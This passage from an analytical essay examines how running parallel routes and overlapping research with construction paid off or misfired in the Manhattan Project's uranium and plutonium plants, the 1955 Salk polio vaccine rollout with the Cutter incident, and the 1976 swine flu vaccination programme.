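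The first racetrack started up that autumn and performed terribly. Tanks leaked, and the magnets pulled them out of line. Welds failed, and the operators, who were new to the machinery, made frequent mistakes. Worst of all, rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. On 15 December Groves shut the racetrack down and sent the coils back to the manufacturer for cleaning. A second racetrack, started in January 1944, did little better. Gosling describes these problems as the result of not having tried the technology in a pilot plant.

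Skipping the pilot plant was probably worthwhile. A pilot plant might well have exposed the dirty oil much more cheaply, but the Army would have had to build it, run it and learn from it before finishing the design of the real plant. It would have saved time only if its lessons had prevented more delay than it caused. The first four racetracks were running together by April 1944, about fourteen months after the groundbreaking and four months late by Groves's schedule. That schedule was very optimistic, so not all of the four-month delay can be blamed on the lack of a pilot plant.

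The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, was a bigger gamble. In September 1943 workers at Oak Ridge began a U-shaped building half a mile long, to house a process for which nobody had yet made an adequate barrier. The engineering company that designed the plant did not have to guarantee that it would work, an extreme form of push funding. The funding allowed construction to start before the science was ready, but it did not ensure that a barrier would be ready on schedule. In early 1944 Groves ordered a crash programme to keep the plant from standing idle.

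Skipping the pilot plants also undermined Nelson's case for parallel routes, which depends on choosing between them while they are still cheap. The committee did this with the centrifuge, which it dropped after tests on a model. But without pilot plants, the project could find out which of the two main methods was better only by building both at full size. Groves accepted this. Lenfle reports that in October 1942 Groves advised scientists to build both if they had to choose between a good method and a promising one.

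### The crisis of 1944

By the spring of 1944, every method was behind schedule. Y-12's second racetrack had produced about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12% by the end of February. This contained roughly 24 grams of uranium-235, and a bomb would need tens of kilograms. In March the Army opened the plant's second stage, which was to enrich the first stage's output further, and found that the equipment needed a complete redesign. K-25 still had no satisfactory barrier. In July 1943 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist in charge of bomb design at Los Alamos, had also warned that a bomb would take three times as much material as previously estimated. Groves had responded by doubling the size of Y-12, but most of the new machinery was not yet working.

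At about the same time, Los Alamos found that its main bomb design would work with uranium but not with plutonium. The project had too little enriched uranium for that design, and it would need a new design to use the plutonium it would soon have.

Oppenheimer then suggested using liquid thermal diffusion, which the scientists had rejected in 1940. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had continued to develop the method on his own and was building a plant of about 100 columns at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. His process could not enrich uranium far enough for a bomb, but Oppenheimer pointed out to Groves that Y-12 could use the slightly enriched uranium it produced as raw material.

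Enriching the uranium slightly by thermal diffusion before it entered the electromagnetic plant helped because each tank could process only so much uranium in a day, whatever the mixture. Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 from about 0.71% to 0.89%, still far below the 80% or 90% that a bomb needs. The feed therefore contained about a quarter more uranium-235, and every tank in the enormously expensive plant produced roughly a quarter more of it.

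Soon after sending people to see Abelson's plant in Philadelphia, Groves gave a contractor, H. K. Ferguson, ninety days from 27 September to get a thermal diffusion plant, S-50, working at Oak Ridge. S-50 had 2,142 columns and was essentially 21 copies of the Philadelphia plant, which saved design time. It needed a great deal of steam, and it could get this from K-25's power station, which was almost finished while K-25 itself was not ready to use it.

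S-50 began production in early 1945. At first it fed Y-12 directly, and so did K-25 when it started up in January. In February the committee planning production concluded that it would be best to run the three plants in series, and K-25's performance confirmed this in April. S-50 enriched natural uranium slightly, K-25 enriched it further, eventually to about 23%, and Y-12 brought it to bomb grade. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb came from this chain.

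### What the models of parallel routes leave out

Lenfle uses this episode to criticise the economic theory of parallel routes. He argues that the models, from Nelson in 1959 to Loch and colleagues in the 2000s, treat parallel work as an either/or choice among solutions the sponsor knows at the start. Such models do not allow for what the Manhattan Project's managers did. They combined the plants, added a route they had previously rejected, and moved people and equipment from one route to another as circumstances changed, most dramatically at Los Alamos.

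Combining routes changes the economics because a route that only partly works can still be useful. In early 1945, K-25 could not make bomb-grade uranium and Y-12 could not make enough of it. A sponsor restricted to either plant would have fallen short, but together they could produce enough. A model that counts only complete successes will therefore overstate the waste in parallel routes whenever a partial success on one route can help another.

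This is possible only for some kinds of project. Lenfle explains that the enrichment plants were easy to join because they all took in uranium and put out more enriched uranium. Each plant could use another's output regardless of how it had been produced. The system was modular, in the sense used in the previous section. By contrast, two half-successful vaccines usually cannot be combined into a successful one, and an air force cannot put the good wing of one fighter together with the good engine of another without redesigning both.

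In Lenfle's account, the enrichment methods purely competed until mid-1944 and were combined afterwards. Gosling describes a more gradual change. In late summer 1943, Groves had already decided to leave out the most troublesome part of K-25, settle for about 50% enrichment, and have Y-12 do the rest. The idea of using thermal diffusion as a first step also predated 1944. In early 1943, a group of the project's scientists reviewed Abelson's work and calculated that a thermal diffusion plant able to reach 90% enrichment would need 21,800 columns, cost about $75 million, and produce nothing before 1946. One of them, Eger Murphree, suggested that a smaller version might replace the lower stages of the gaseous diffusion plant, but the committee decided against it.

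A useful combination of methods was available to the managers more than a year before they adopted it. They were slow partly because they judged each method by whether it could produce a bomb by itself. Organisational problems also delayed them. Roosevelt had told them to keep the Navy out of the project, Groves had not kept up with Abelson's progress, and secrecy rules meant that most scientists knew only about their own method. Lenfle stresses that combining routes requires someone who can see all of them and has the authority to rearrange them. Groves, Oppenheimer and Conant were in that position, but even they were slow to see that the methods could be combined.

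### What the plants cost

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, published a breakdown of the project's costs to the end of 1945, including both construction and operation.

| Plant | Method | Cost to end of 1945 | Share of project total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-25 | Gaseous diffusion | $512.2 million | 27% |
| Y-12 | Electromagnetic | $477.6 million | 25% |
| S-50 | Thermal diffusion | $15.7 million | 0.8% |
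| All three | | $1,005.5 million | 53% |
| Whole project | | $1,889.6 million | 100% |

The cost figures for the three plants exclude their share of the $156 million that the Army spent on headquarters and utilities at Oak Ridge. Gosling gives a somewhat higher total for the project, about $2.2 billion by the end of the war.

Both large plants cost about five times what the planners had first expected. In 1941 the committee had allowed at most $100 million for separating the uranium. The four-way programme of May 1942 was expected to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, or something like $100 million per method. In December 1942 Bush's report to Roosevelt itemised $500 million for the entire project, which is about what K-25 alone would cost. Some of the increase came from redesigns and retrofits caused by haste. But the plants also had to be larger because the bomb turned out to need much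 more uranium, and a slower project would have had to pay for that too. The figures do not show how much each cause added.

The sums were enormous for a research project but small compared with the cost of the war. Brookings estimates that the war cost the United States about $3.3 trillion in 1996 dollars, or nearly $2.5 billion a day if spread evenly from Pearl Harbor to Japan's surrender. The whole Manhattan Project cost $21.6 billion in the same dollars, about as much as nine days of the war. If Roosevelt thought there was even a modest chance that the bomb would shorten the war by months, it was easy to justify building two half-billion-dollar plants instead of one.

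Materials and workers were scarcer than money. In the Groueff interview, Conant said that everything had depended on Groves getting top priority for them, which meant taking them from projects important to the immediate war effort. Copper was so short that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury, mostly to wind Y-12's magnets. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using a seventh of the electricity produced in the country. A sponsor can run parallel routes only if it can get enough people and materials for all of them, and in 1943 that required the president's backing as well as funding.

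### What one route would have delivered

One way to estimate how much time the extra routes saved is to consider what each plant could have done by August 1945 without the others.

S-50 would have delivered nothing useful for a bomb. Even the far larger version that the scientists considered in early 1943 would have been too late.

K-25 would not have produced a bomb by then either. The plant as built could not make highly enriched uranium until 1946. This comparison is a little unfair, because Groves would not have cut the final stages if K-25 had been the only route. But the missing barrier would have delayed a complete plant as it delayed the reduced one, and the stages he cut were the most troublesome, so gaseous diffusion alone seems unlikely to have produced a uranium bomb before 1946.

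Of the three plants, only Y-12 might on its own have produced enough enriched uranium for the bomb, and it would have finished later, though it is hard to say by how much. K-25 did not start production until January 1945 and reached 23% enrichment only near the end of the war, so it improved Y-12's supply for a few months at most. A delay of weeks or months is therefore more plausible than one of a year. If Y-12 had been the only plant, Groves could have given it some of the workers and equipment that went to K-25, but extra workers would not have solved most of its problems in 1943 and early 1944.

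S-50's contribution is easier to estimate. The usual estimate is that it brought forward the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb by about a week. Lenfle writes that using thermal diffusion, and later gaseous diffusion, to feed Y-12 very probably saved the uranium route. If the one-week estimate is right, gaseous diffusion deserves most of the credit, and the late addition of S-50 was helpful but not decisive. S-50 was still cheap. It cost $15.7 million, or about $2.2 million for each day gained, and would have paid for itself if it had shortened the war by two hours. Historians disagree about how far the atomic bombs caused Japan to surrender, so it is uncertain whether S-50 shortened the war at all.

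The choice in 1942 was which route to back, and the evidence favours Conant, although nobody that year recommended the arrangement that eventually worked. The Lewis committee, the most thorough review of the year, ranked gaseous diffusion first. If Groves had followed its advice and built only a small electromagnetic plant, he would almost certainly have had no uranium bomb in August 1945. The committee that had nearly chosen to rely entirely on Lawrence's electromagnetic method a few weeks earlier would have done better, but would still have taken longer than the project did.

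Pursuing several routes to enriched uranium did not bring forward the first atomic explosion, because the Army tested a plutonium bomb three weeks before it dropped the uranium one. Uranium was insurance in case plutonium failed, which seemed likely in 1944, when the project had no working design for a plutonium bomb. Even with the parallel routes, the project missed its original timetable. The scientists who met in May 1942 had predicted six bombs by July 1944. Their forecast was wrong by a year, as Conant remarked when he saw it again in 1965.

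After the war, running costs became more important relative to speed. The Army closed S-50 in September 1945 and that month also shut down the first stage of Y-12, which K-25 had made unnecessary. It shut down most of Y-12's second stage by the end of 1946. K-25, which had started too late to supply a bomb by itself, went on producing enriched uranium until 1964.

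## The Manhattan Project's plutonium plant, built before the science was settled

The plutonium in the first atomic explosion came from Hanford, a site in Washington State. The Army and DuPont built a $390 million plant there while scientists were still working out how it should operate. Hanford is the Manhattan Project's clearest case of research, design and construction overlapping.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A chain reaction in a reactor turns a little of the uranium into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. But the process needed a large reactor and a chemical works that could handle intensely radioactive material, and nobody had built either.

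### A plant ordered before the first chain reaction

When the Army joined the project in June 1942, no experiment had shown that the process would work. As Groves recalls in *Groves on Making the Bomb*, an extract from his memoirs, the first proof came on 2 December 1942, when scientists at the University of Chicago achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. By then the project's leaders had been going ahead at full speed for weeks, and planning for the main plant had begun.

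On 5 October, Groves asked the scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an answer like "within twenty-five or fifty per cent", but they told him their estimate was correct within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. He did not wait for a better estimate. According to Gosling, he gave the scientists a week to choose a reactor design, arguing that even a wrong decision was better than none.

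DuPont was more cautious. Its president, Walter Carpenter, likened the job to "perpetual motion", according to the Nuclear Museum's *DuPont and the Manhattan Project*. In November DuPont staff spent three days reviewing the research and found grave difficulties but no obviously fatal ones. The company urged the government to compare plutonium with the other methods before committing itself, which led to the Lewis committee's tour of the laboratories. DuPont accepted the job on 21 December for its costs plus one dollar, leaving the government with the financial risk.

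The rule for starting a stage early shows roughly how good the odds had to be. On Brookings's figures, Hanford cost about as much as 1.8 days of the war. If plutonium had only a 10% chance of success, (1 − p)/p is 9, so building early was worthwhile if success would then shorten the war by more than about 16 days (9 × 1.8). This counts only the money the United States would save and assumes that failure would make the whole plant worthless.

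### Research, design and construction at once

Groves later wrote that "we assumed success long before there was any real basis for the assumption" (quoted in Lenfle). He thought there was no other way to shorten the project enough. These dates, mostly from Gosling, show how closely the stages overlapped.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 December 1942 | Scientists in Chicago achieve the first chain reaction |
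| 21 December 1942 | DuPont agrees to build the plant |
| February 1943 | DuPont starts a pilot plant at Oak Ridge and chooses a cooling method for Hanford |
| 27 August 1943 | Work starts on the cooling plant for Hanford's first reactor |
| 4 November 1943 | The pilot reactor starts up |
| Spring 1944 | Los Alamos receives plutonium from the pilot plant |
| 27 September 1944 | Hanford's first reactor starts up and soon fails |
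| 25 December 1944 | The reactor yields its first batch of treated uranium |
| 2 February 1945 | Los Alamos receives the first plutonium from Hanford |

In September 1943, the government and DuPont set out the state of knowledge in the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. Hanford was to produce about a pound of plutonium a day. So far, scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound, using a different method. The pilot plant could not help much with the design of the main reactors because DuPont had to design both at the same time. To save time, DuPont cooled the pilot reactor with air, whereas Hanford would use river water. The pilot reactor's estimated capacity was also less than 0.5% of a single Hanford reactor's.

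Even the choice of water as the coolant came late. DuPont's engineers had ranked it last of four options, with helium first. New results from Chicago made water look feasible, and in late February 1943 Crawford Greenewalt, who coordinated the work for DuPont, reluctantly switched to it. That same month, the Army opened an office at Hanford to buy the land.

DuPont did not overlap everything. In the summer of 1943 it was short of workers and finished drawings, so it stopped work on the chemical separation plants and concentrated on the first reactor. By the end of the year it had dug only two huge holes for them. This probably caused little delay, because the separation plants could not be used until a reactor had produced some plutonium. The pause also gave chemists at the pilot plant time to find that the process DuPont had chosen did not suit one stage of the work but that an alternative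 did. DuPont used the alternative at Hanford.

Building a vaccine factory early risks only money, but Hanford could also endanger people. According to the memorandum, no precautions could guarantee safety, especially with the process only partly developed, and losing the cooling water for even a few seconds might cause a catastrophe. The planners could not remove that danger in the time they had, so they relied partly on distance, placing the reactors six or seven miles apart and keeping the operating area at least twenty miles from any town of more than 1,000 people.

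### The reactor that shut itself down

Just after midnight on 27 September 1944, Hanford's first reactor reached a higher power than any reactor before it. About three hours later the power began to fall, and by the evening of the 28th the reactor had stopped. The next morning it restarted, climbed to its previous level, then declined again.

In the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, Greenewalt remembers plotting the decline that night and recognising a pattern of radioactive decay. The physicists John Wheeler and Enrico Fermi traced the decline to xenon-135, a gas that forms as a reactor runs. Xenon absorbs the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, so the reaction stopped as the gas built up. The xenon then decayed, and the reaction could start again.

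The remedy was to load more uranium, and the reactor had room for it. The scientists had calculated that about 1,500 tubes of uranium would be enough, but DuPont had built 2,004. Bankoff (2004), who worked on the reactor's design and early operation, recalls in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that its power became steady at about 1,950 tubes. By November it was running smoothly.

DuPont could not have added the tubes afterwards. Operating a reactor makes its structure radioactive, and the memorandum had warned that this might make alterations impossible for months. Building a replacement would also have taken too long. DuPont needed about seven months to build the first reactor itself, and another four months passed between its start-up and the first delivery of plutonium. At that pace, a larger reactor begun in October 1944 would have delivered its first plutonium around September 1945,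 after Japan's surrender.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the margin. Bankoff credits Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design team, who he says added one-third, following normal practice in chemical engineering. George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, told an interviewer that he and Greenewalt had agreed early on to keep a "safety factor against misadventure", according to the Nuclear Museum. According to another Nuclear Museum account, Graves played a critical role, but Wheeler had urged the change. Some of the project's scientists had complained that DuPont was being too cautious.

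The contract may have encouraged this caution. Roger Rohrbacher, a Hanford veteran, repeated a story that Greenewalt asked Groves who would get the blame if the plant failed, and Groves replied by asking how many more tubes he wanted. Whether or not the story is true, the government was paying for the tubes, while DuPont's reputation would suffer if the reactor failed. This gave DuPont a reason to build more than it needed, which is usually wasteful, but at Hanford the extra tubes saved the reactor.

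A sponsor who waited for the pilot plant's results could easily have built the same reactor and met the same problem. The pilot reactor at Oak Ridge had been running for almost eleven months when the problem appeared at Hanford, but the effect was too weak to identify at its low power. Leona Woods Marshall, a physicist at Hanford, remembered signs of trouble at Oak Ridge that might have meant poisoning, but nobody could prove it.

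### Plutonium that did not suit the bomb

The pilot plant did give warning of a more serious problem. Los Alamos was working mainly on a bomb design called the gun, which its scientists expected to work with either uranium or plutonium. They put most of their effort into the plutonium version because they thought it would need only minor changes to work with uranium. A small group studied a backup design called implosion.

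The laboratory's first plutonium had come from a cyclotron, a research machine that could make only specks of it. In April 1944 the laboratory received the first samples from the pilot reactor and found that their atoms split spontaneously at five times the rate of those in the cyclotron samples, which made the plutonium unsuitable for the gun. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that a reactor might produce an unwanted isotope with this effect. The scientists kept checking, but the results did not change, and on 17 July the project's leaders abandoned the plutonium gun.

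By then the first reactor and the first separation plant at Hanford were almost complete, and the second reactor was half built. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that about $340 million of the $390 million spent on Hanford went on the plant and the rest on operations. Annual spending is apparently unknown, according to Brookings. But a graph discussed on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) shows that the project's construction workforce had peaked early in 1944, so the Army had probably spent or committed most of the construction money before it learned that the plutonium would not suit the gun design.

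Groves kept building. He could not recover most of that money, so he only had to compare the remaining cost with the chance that Los Alamos would find another way to use the plutonium. Uranium enrichment was also going badly that summer, so he had little reason to give up on plutonium.

The backup group had begun experiments in 1943 under the physicist Seth Neddermeyer, with low priority and little attention from the rest of the laboratory. Late that year the mathematician John von Neumann visited and suggested improvements that excited Oppenheimer, who put the chemist George Kistiakowsky in charge of perfecting the method. The Physics History Network's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* lists the laboratory's groups and their leaders. By early 1944, implosion had its own deputy division leader, as the gun did, and more groups joined the work in June. The backup was therefore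 already growing when the crisis came.

Lenfle reports that Oppenheimer then moved the laboratory's resources onto implosion within two weeks. Two new divisions, under Kistiakowsky and the physicist Robert Bacher, took on most of the work, and the gun was left to a single group. In case the measurements were misleading, Oppenheimer wrote to Groves on 18 July that work on the plutonium gun should stop at once, but in a way that let the laboratory resume it at any time in the next month and lose no more than a month. He wanted to keep all the essential people and equipment for that month.

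Success was still far from certain. In August Groves told General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, that implosion bombs might be ready in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well. The later *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* reported that scientific difficulties had "dissipated" those hopes, and that military plans now relied on the uranium gun. The scientists did not settle the implosion design until about the end of February 1945. They tested it successfully on 16 July, a year after abandoning the plutonium gun.

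### How the project survived bad news

Spare capacity saved the reactor because the reactor only needed more uranium than the scientists had calculated, and DuPont had left room for it. Extra tubes could not have made the plutonium suitable for the gun-type bomb. That problem required a different bomb design, which the project needed to have already started developing.

The backup was cheap compared with the plant it protected. Los Alamos cost $74 million to the end of 1945, less than a fifth of what Hanford cost, and the early implosion group accounted for only a small part of Los Alamos's spending. Nelson's advice to run parallel routes while they are cheap therefore also applies to overlapping stages. A sponsor building one very expensive plant at risk can still afford several approaches to the design work that will determine whether the plant is useful.

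The project also spent $27 million on plants to make heavy water, which Wellerstein describes as a backup in case graphite proved unsuitable for the Hanford reactors. Graphite worked, and the project never used the heavy water on a large scale. Nobody could have been sure of that in advance, so the backup was not necessarily a waste of money.

The small group that had kept working on implosion as an alternative had to grow. Oppenheimer could enlarge it quickly because the uranium gun was well advanced and needed fewer people, he had the authority to move them, and they were already at the same laboratory. Los Alamos also held a weekly meeting to tell scientists about one another's work, despite the secrecy elsewhere in the project.

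Samples from the pilot plant revealed the problem ten months before Hanford's first delivery of plutonium in February 1945. Without them, Los Alamos would have had no reactor-made plutonium to test until that delivery. By overlapping the pilot plant with the main one, DuPont lost much of the usual chance to learn before building, but the samples still came early enough to change the bomb.

The overlap saved roughly 7 to 18 months. The first delivery of plutonium came about 17 months after work began on the first reactor's cooling plant. If the Army had waited to build until Los Alamos tested the pilot plant's plutonium in April 1944, the same 17 months would have put the first delivery in September 1945. If it had waited for a settled bomb design that could use plutonium, the delivery would have come in the summer of 1946. The saving may have been smaller, because a plant with finished drawings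 might have gone up faster.

### Luck and selective memory

One could argue that Hanford was simply lucky. The reactor needed about 1,950 of its 2,004 tubes, so it had less than 3% to spare. Bankoff points out that a stronger xenon effect would have made the reactor inoperable. He thinks the United States would then probably have had to invade Japan, but this is less certain because the uranium bomb did not depend on Hanford.

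The planners had foreseen this kind of trouble, however. A year before start-up, the memorandum warned that by-products might "poison" the reactor and that the design needed a reserve to overcome this. It also warned that the reactor might produce little-known forms of plutonium, but only as a problem for purification, not for the bomb. The spare tubes and the backup group were deliberate precautions. But the planners did not know how strong the poisoning would be, and by Bankoff's account the margin was an ordinary engineering allowance, so they were fortunate that it was large enough.

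They were also lucky that some problems never arose. The memorandum listed many other ways the plant might fail, such as radiation damaging the graphite or corrosion blocking the cooling water. The failure of as few as 15 tubes in the worst places could stop a reactor. If there were five such independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of ruining the plant, the chance of escaping all five would be only 59%. A history of what went wrong at Hanford naturally concentrates on the problems the project solved, so it can make the project look less risky than it was.

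Historians also have more reason to study a crash programme that succeeded than one that failed. Thayer, in *Management of the Hanford Engineer Works in World War II* (1996), identifies 38 principal reasons for Hanford's success. It is hard to tell from one success which of them mattered, since some failed programmes may have had many of the same strengths. Managers may not remember how the project worked. Lenfle and Loch, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management*, observe that modern project management traces its roots to the Manhattan Project but teaches an orderly sequence of phases that the project violated.

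Germany and Japan failed to build a wartime bomb, but neither built a plant like Hanford before the science was ready, so their failures don't show how often that gamble goes wrong. Gosling reports that Germany never formed a coherent strategy and that shortages held back Japan's research. Wellerstein adds that the Germans never came close to industrial production. The useful comparisons are with programmes that spent heavily in advance, received bad news and could not find a use for what they had bought.

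## Two earlier vaccine programmes: polio in 1955 and swine flu in 1976

In 1976 the US government ordered enough vaccine for most of the population to prevent an influenza epidemic that never came. Two decades earlier, a charity had taken a similar financial risk on a polio vaccine. The vaccine worked, but some of it gave children polio. Both sponsors could afford to lose the money they risked by making vaccine early. The harm began when officials also started giving it to people early.

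### The polio foundation's advance order

Jonas Salk, a researcher in Pittsburgh, made his vaccine by killing polio virus with formaldehyde. The dead virus could not cause the disease but still prompted the body to make antibodies. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity that ran the March of Dimes appeal, sponsored a large trial in 1954 and expected the result the following spring.

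Inoculations for the 1955 polio season would have to begin as soon as the trial result came out, but producing enough vaccine took months. *Time* reported in 1954 that the foundation was therefore taking a "$9,000,000 gamble" by ordering 25 million cc at once, to add to the 2 million it already had. A dose was 1 cc, so the price was about 36 cents a dose. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), the foundation placed the order with five companies in August 1954, to encourage them to stay in production after the trial. *Polio Vaccine Answer Scheduled This Spring* reported that early in 1955 the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, still did not know whether the vaccine had prevented a single case of paralytic polio.

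Under the rule for starting a stage early, if the trial had an even chance of success, the order was worthwhile as long as having vaccine for that summer was worth more than $9 million. The companies had their first production lots ready for government review in January 1955, five months after the order. If they had waited for the April trial result, they might have had nothing ready until September, when most of the polio season was over.

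Producing early did waste some vaccine. By November 1954, tests on doses left over from the trial had shown that the preservative was weakening them, and the companies had to throw away several million doses. A company that had waited until April would have known to leave the preservative out.

### The trial and the licence

The foundation had planned to vaccinate second-grade children and compare them with unvaccinated children in the first and third grades. Thomas Francis, the University of Michigan scientist asked to evaluate the trial, wanted a stricter test. According to Time's *Closing in on Polio*, children in all three grades in twelve states would be injected, half with the vaccine and half with an inert placebo. Doctors in those states would not know who had received the vaccine, so that knowledge could not influence their diagnoses. The trial cost $7.5 million, by Time's figure,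 less than the advance order. It followed about 1.8 million children, of whom roughly half a million received the vaccine. On 12 April 1955 Francis announced that the vaccine was 90% effective against paralytic polio, according to the Science History Institute's *Jonas Salk and Albert Bruce Sabin*. *Fool's-gold science* puts the protection at 80% to 90%.

The vaccine these children received had passed unusually careful checks. The manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the Public Health Service laboratory that regulated vaccines all tested it for live virus. In March 1954, two of the first six lots tested by the government laboratory failed, and two more had failed the manufacturers' own tests. The foundation's advisers postponed the trial by four weeks to review more vaccine. The foundation also used vaccine from only the two largest producers, Parke-Davis and Eli Lilly, to keep the product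 consistent. Cutter Laboratories, a smaller company in California, had made lots that passed the tests, but no child in the trial received them.

The government licensed six companies, including Cutter, within hours of Francis's announcement (*'Injections-While-You-Dance'* describes the press attention that day). It could act so quickly because the companies had been sending it records and samples since January. By 27 April it had released 40 lots, and nearly 5 million people had received a first injection.

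But it no longer required three laboratories to test every lot. It released most lots after reading the manufacturer's records, which was normal practice for established vaccines. Government scientists had finished their own cell-culture tests for live virus on only about half the lots, and their monkey tests on six lots.

### The Cutter incident

On 25 April the Public Health Service learned that a child in Chicago had become paralysed about a week after receiving Cutter's vaccine. The next day it heard of five more cases in California. On 27 April the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and within an hour the company had notified its distributors.

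The evidence against Cutter's vaccine was strong. By late May the Public Health Service had counted 69 polio cases, 59 of them paralytic, among about 409,000 people who had received it. This was a rate of 17 per 100,000, compared with less than 1 per 100,000 for the other manufacturers' vaccines. In 43 of the 55 paralytic Cutter cases with complete records, paralysis began in the injected limb. Monkeys injected with live virus had shown a similar pattern. Another 35 cases occurred among the parents and siblings of children who had received Cutter's vaccine.

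Later counts are much higher and differ from one another. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that 120,000 children received live virus, of whom 70,000 had mild polio, 200 were left permanently disabled and ten died. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines to lower costs* gives 220,000 infections, 164 people paralysed and ten deaths. Most polio infections cause no symptoms, so any total for infections is an estimate. Some totals may also include people who caught the virus from vaccinated children.

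Live virus got into the vaccine because the formaldehyde treatment was less reliable than the manufacturers believed. They expected it to kill the virus at a predictable rate, so that a long enough treatment would leave a wide margin of safety, but they quite often found live virus after the treatment should have finished. Treanor (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of a book by the vaccine specialist Paul Offit, blames a combination of causes, including a process that the manufacturers did not completely understand. The Swedish researcher Sven Gard had already presented evidence that Salk's procedure was ineffective, but Salk did not make the changes he proposed, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

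The companies threw away the batches in which they found live virus, but they did not have to tell the government about them. Their records covered only the lots they wanted to sell, so regulators could not see how often the process was failing. The failure rate mattered because a test examines only a sample of each lot and can miss a little live virus. The more lots a factory contaminates, the more likely it is that a lot that passes contains live virus. Suppose a test catches 90% of contaminated lots. If 1% of a factory's lots are contaminated, about one in 1,000 of those that pass will contain live virus. If half are contaminated, about one in 11 will.

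### What the haste contributed

The advance order put money at risk, but it did not require anyone to inject the vaccine before checking it. Releasing the lots was a separate decision, and Cutter's lots would have harmed nobody if the government had kept them in storage for another month. The order probably did increase the number of bad lots, because it encouraged the companies to produce on a large scale before they had mastered the process.

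Repeating the manufacturers' tests might not have been enough. The government's laboratory had caught two bad lots out of six in 1954, which suggests a second set of tests was valuable. But after the incident the Public Health Service concluded that simply repeating tests added little to safety. It preferred to require larger and more uniform samples, test at more points in the process, and send scientists into the factories. It also wanted to know about the lots that had failed.

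Much of this work could have taken place earlier without delaying the vaccine. After the first cases, the Public Health Service took about a month to collect the missing records, begin inspecting the factories in detail and agree new requirements. It could have done the same over several months that winter, while the companies were building up stocks and Francis was analysing the trial. Officials did inspect the factories that autumn and winter, but these were general inspections.

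Haste also caused delays. On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended suspending vaccinations nationwide. The government had released about 9 million cc before the suspension, but it released only 1.8 million cc from late May, when new requirements were introduced, to 8 July. Some companies were having trouble making vaccine that consistently passed testing.

The vaccine was nevertheless a success. In 1958, Time reported that paralytic polio had fallen by 80% over the vaccine's four seasons of use, from 7,886 cases in the first nine months of 1955 to 1,576 so far that year. Health officials attributed most of the decline to the vaccine. The advance order brought this benefit forward by several months, but much of it would have come anyway.

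### Buying vaccine for a possible epidemic

Officials knew in 1955 that polio would return every summer, but the swine flu programme began with far less certainty. Early in 1976 an influenza virus resembling that of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 500,000 Americans, infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a government-commissioned history by a political scientist and a physician, reports one death, thirteen sick men and as many as 500 infections. By March nobody had found the virus spreading between people anywhere else.

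The decision was urgent because manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. Sencer and Millar (2006) explain in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that manufacturers would normally have slaughtered the roosters at that point, and then could not have resumed production for several months. In 1976, David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, and Donald Millar helped organise the programme there.

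When the CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March, most thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2% and 20%, but they did not state these figures in the meeting. Three days later Sencer wrote a memo that called a widespread epidemic a "strong possibility" and recommended immunising 213 million people in three months. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. Officials had described the threat with increasing confidence over those five days, although the advisers' evidence had not changed.

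President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, and Congress provided $135 million. Injections were to start that summer, whether or not the virus had reappeared. The CDC argued that it could not wait for another outbreak, because a vaccinated person needs about two weeks to become immune, while influenza makes people ill within days and air travellers could quickly carry it across the country. Officials also worried about how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

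Manufacturing at risk again caused some waste. Parke-Davis mistakenly made several million doses against a slightly different virus. The spring trials showed that one dose did not work well for children, but nobody had tested two because the programme had assumed one dose per person. A second set of trials lasted until November, when there was enough of the suitable vaccine for only about one child in twelve.

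The longest delay came when insurers refused to cover the manufacturers for injuries, and the manufacturers then refused to bottle the vaccine. In August Congress passed a law under which injured people would claim against the government instead. The government had already taken on the cost of making unneeded vaccine, and now it also took on most of the financial risk of injuries from it.

### More than 40 million injections

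Vaccination began on 1 October. Over the next eleven weeks, more than 40 million civilians received the vaccine, or 45 million by Sencer and Millar's count. The epidemic did not appear. Neustadt and Fineberg mention a single case that autumn which investigators could not trace directly to pigs.

In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes death. The CDC showed no interest in a single case when the state's immunisation officer called, but he found earlier reports of the same complication in medical journals. More cases soon followed. On 16 December the government suspended the programme to investigate, and mass vaccination never resumed.

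By January 1977 officials estimated that vaccination raised the risk of the syndrome about elevenfold, to 1 in 105,000, with a 1 in 2 million risk of death. Among 40 million people, that would mean roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths, about nine-tenths of which would not have been expected without vaccination. An earlier estimate put the increase at about sevenfold, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. Sencer and Millar accept that there appeared to be more cases than chance would explain, but they consider it unclear whether the vaccine caused them.

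### Whether to decide once or twice

Neustadt and Fineberg criticise Sencer for combining two decisions with different deadlines. Because of the egg supply, the government had to decide in March whether to make vaccine, but it could have waited until the summer or later to decide whether to use it. They suggest that Sencer could have prepared for mass vaccination but made it depend on a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a certain size.

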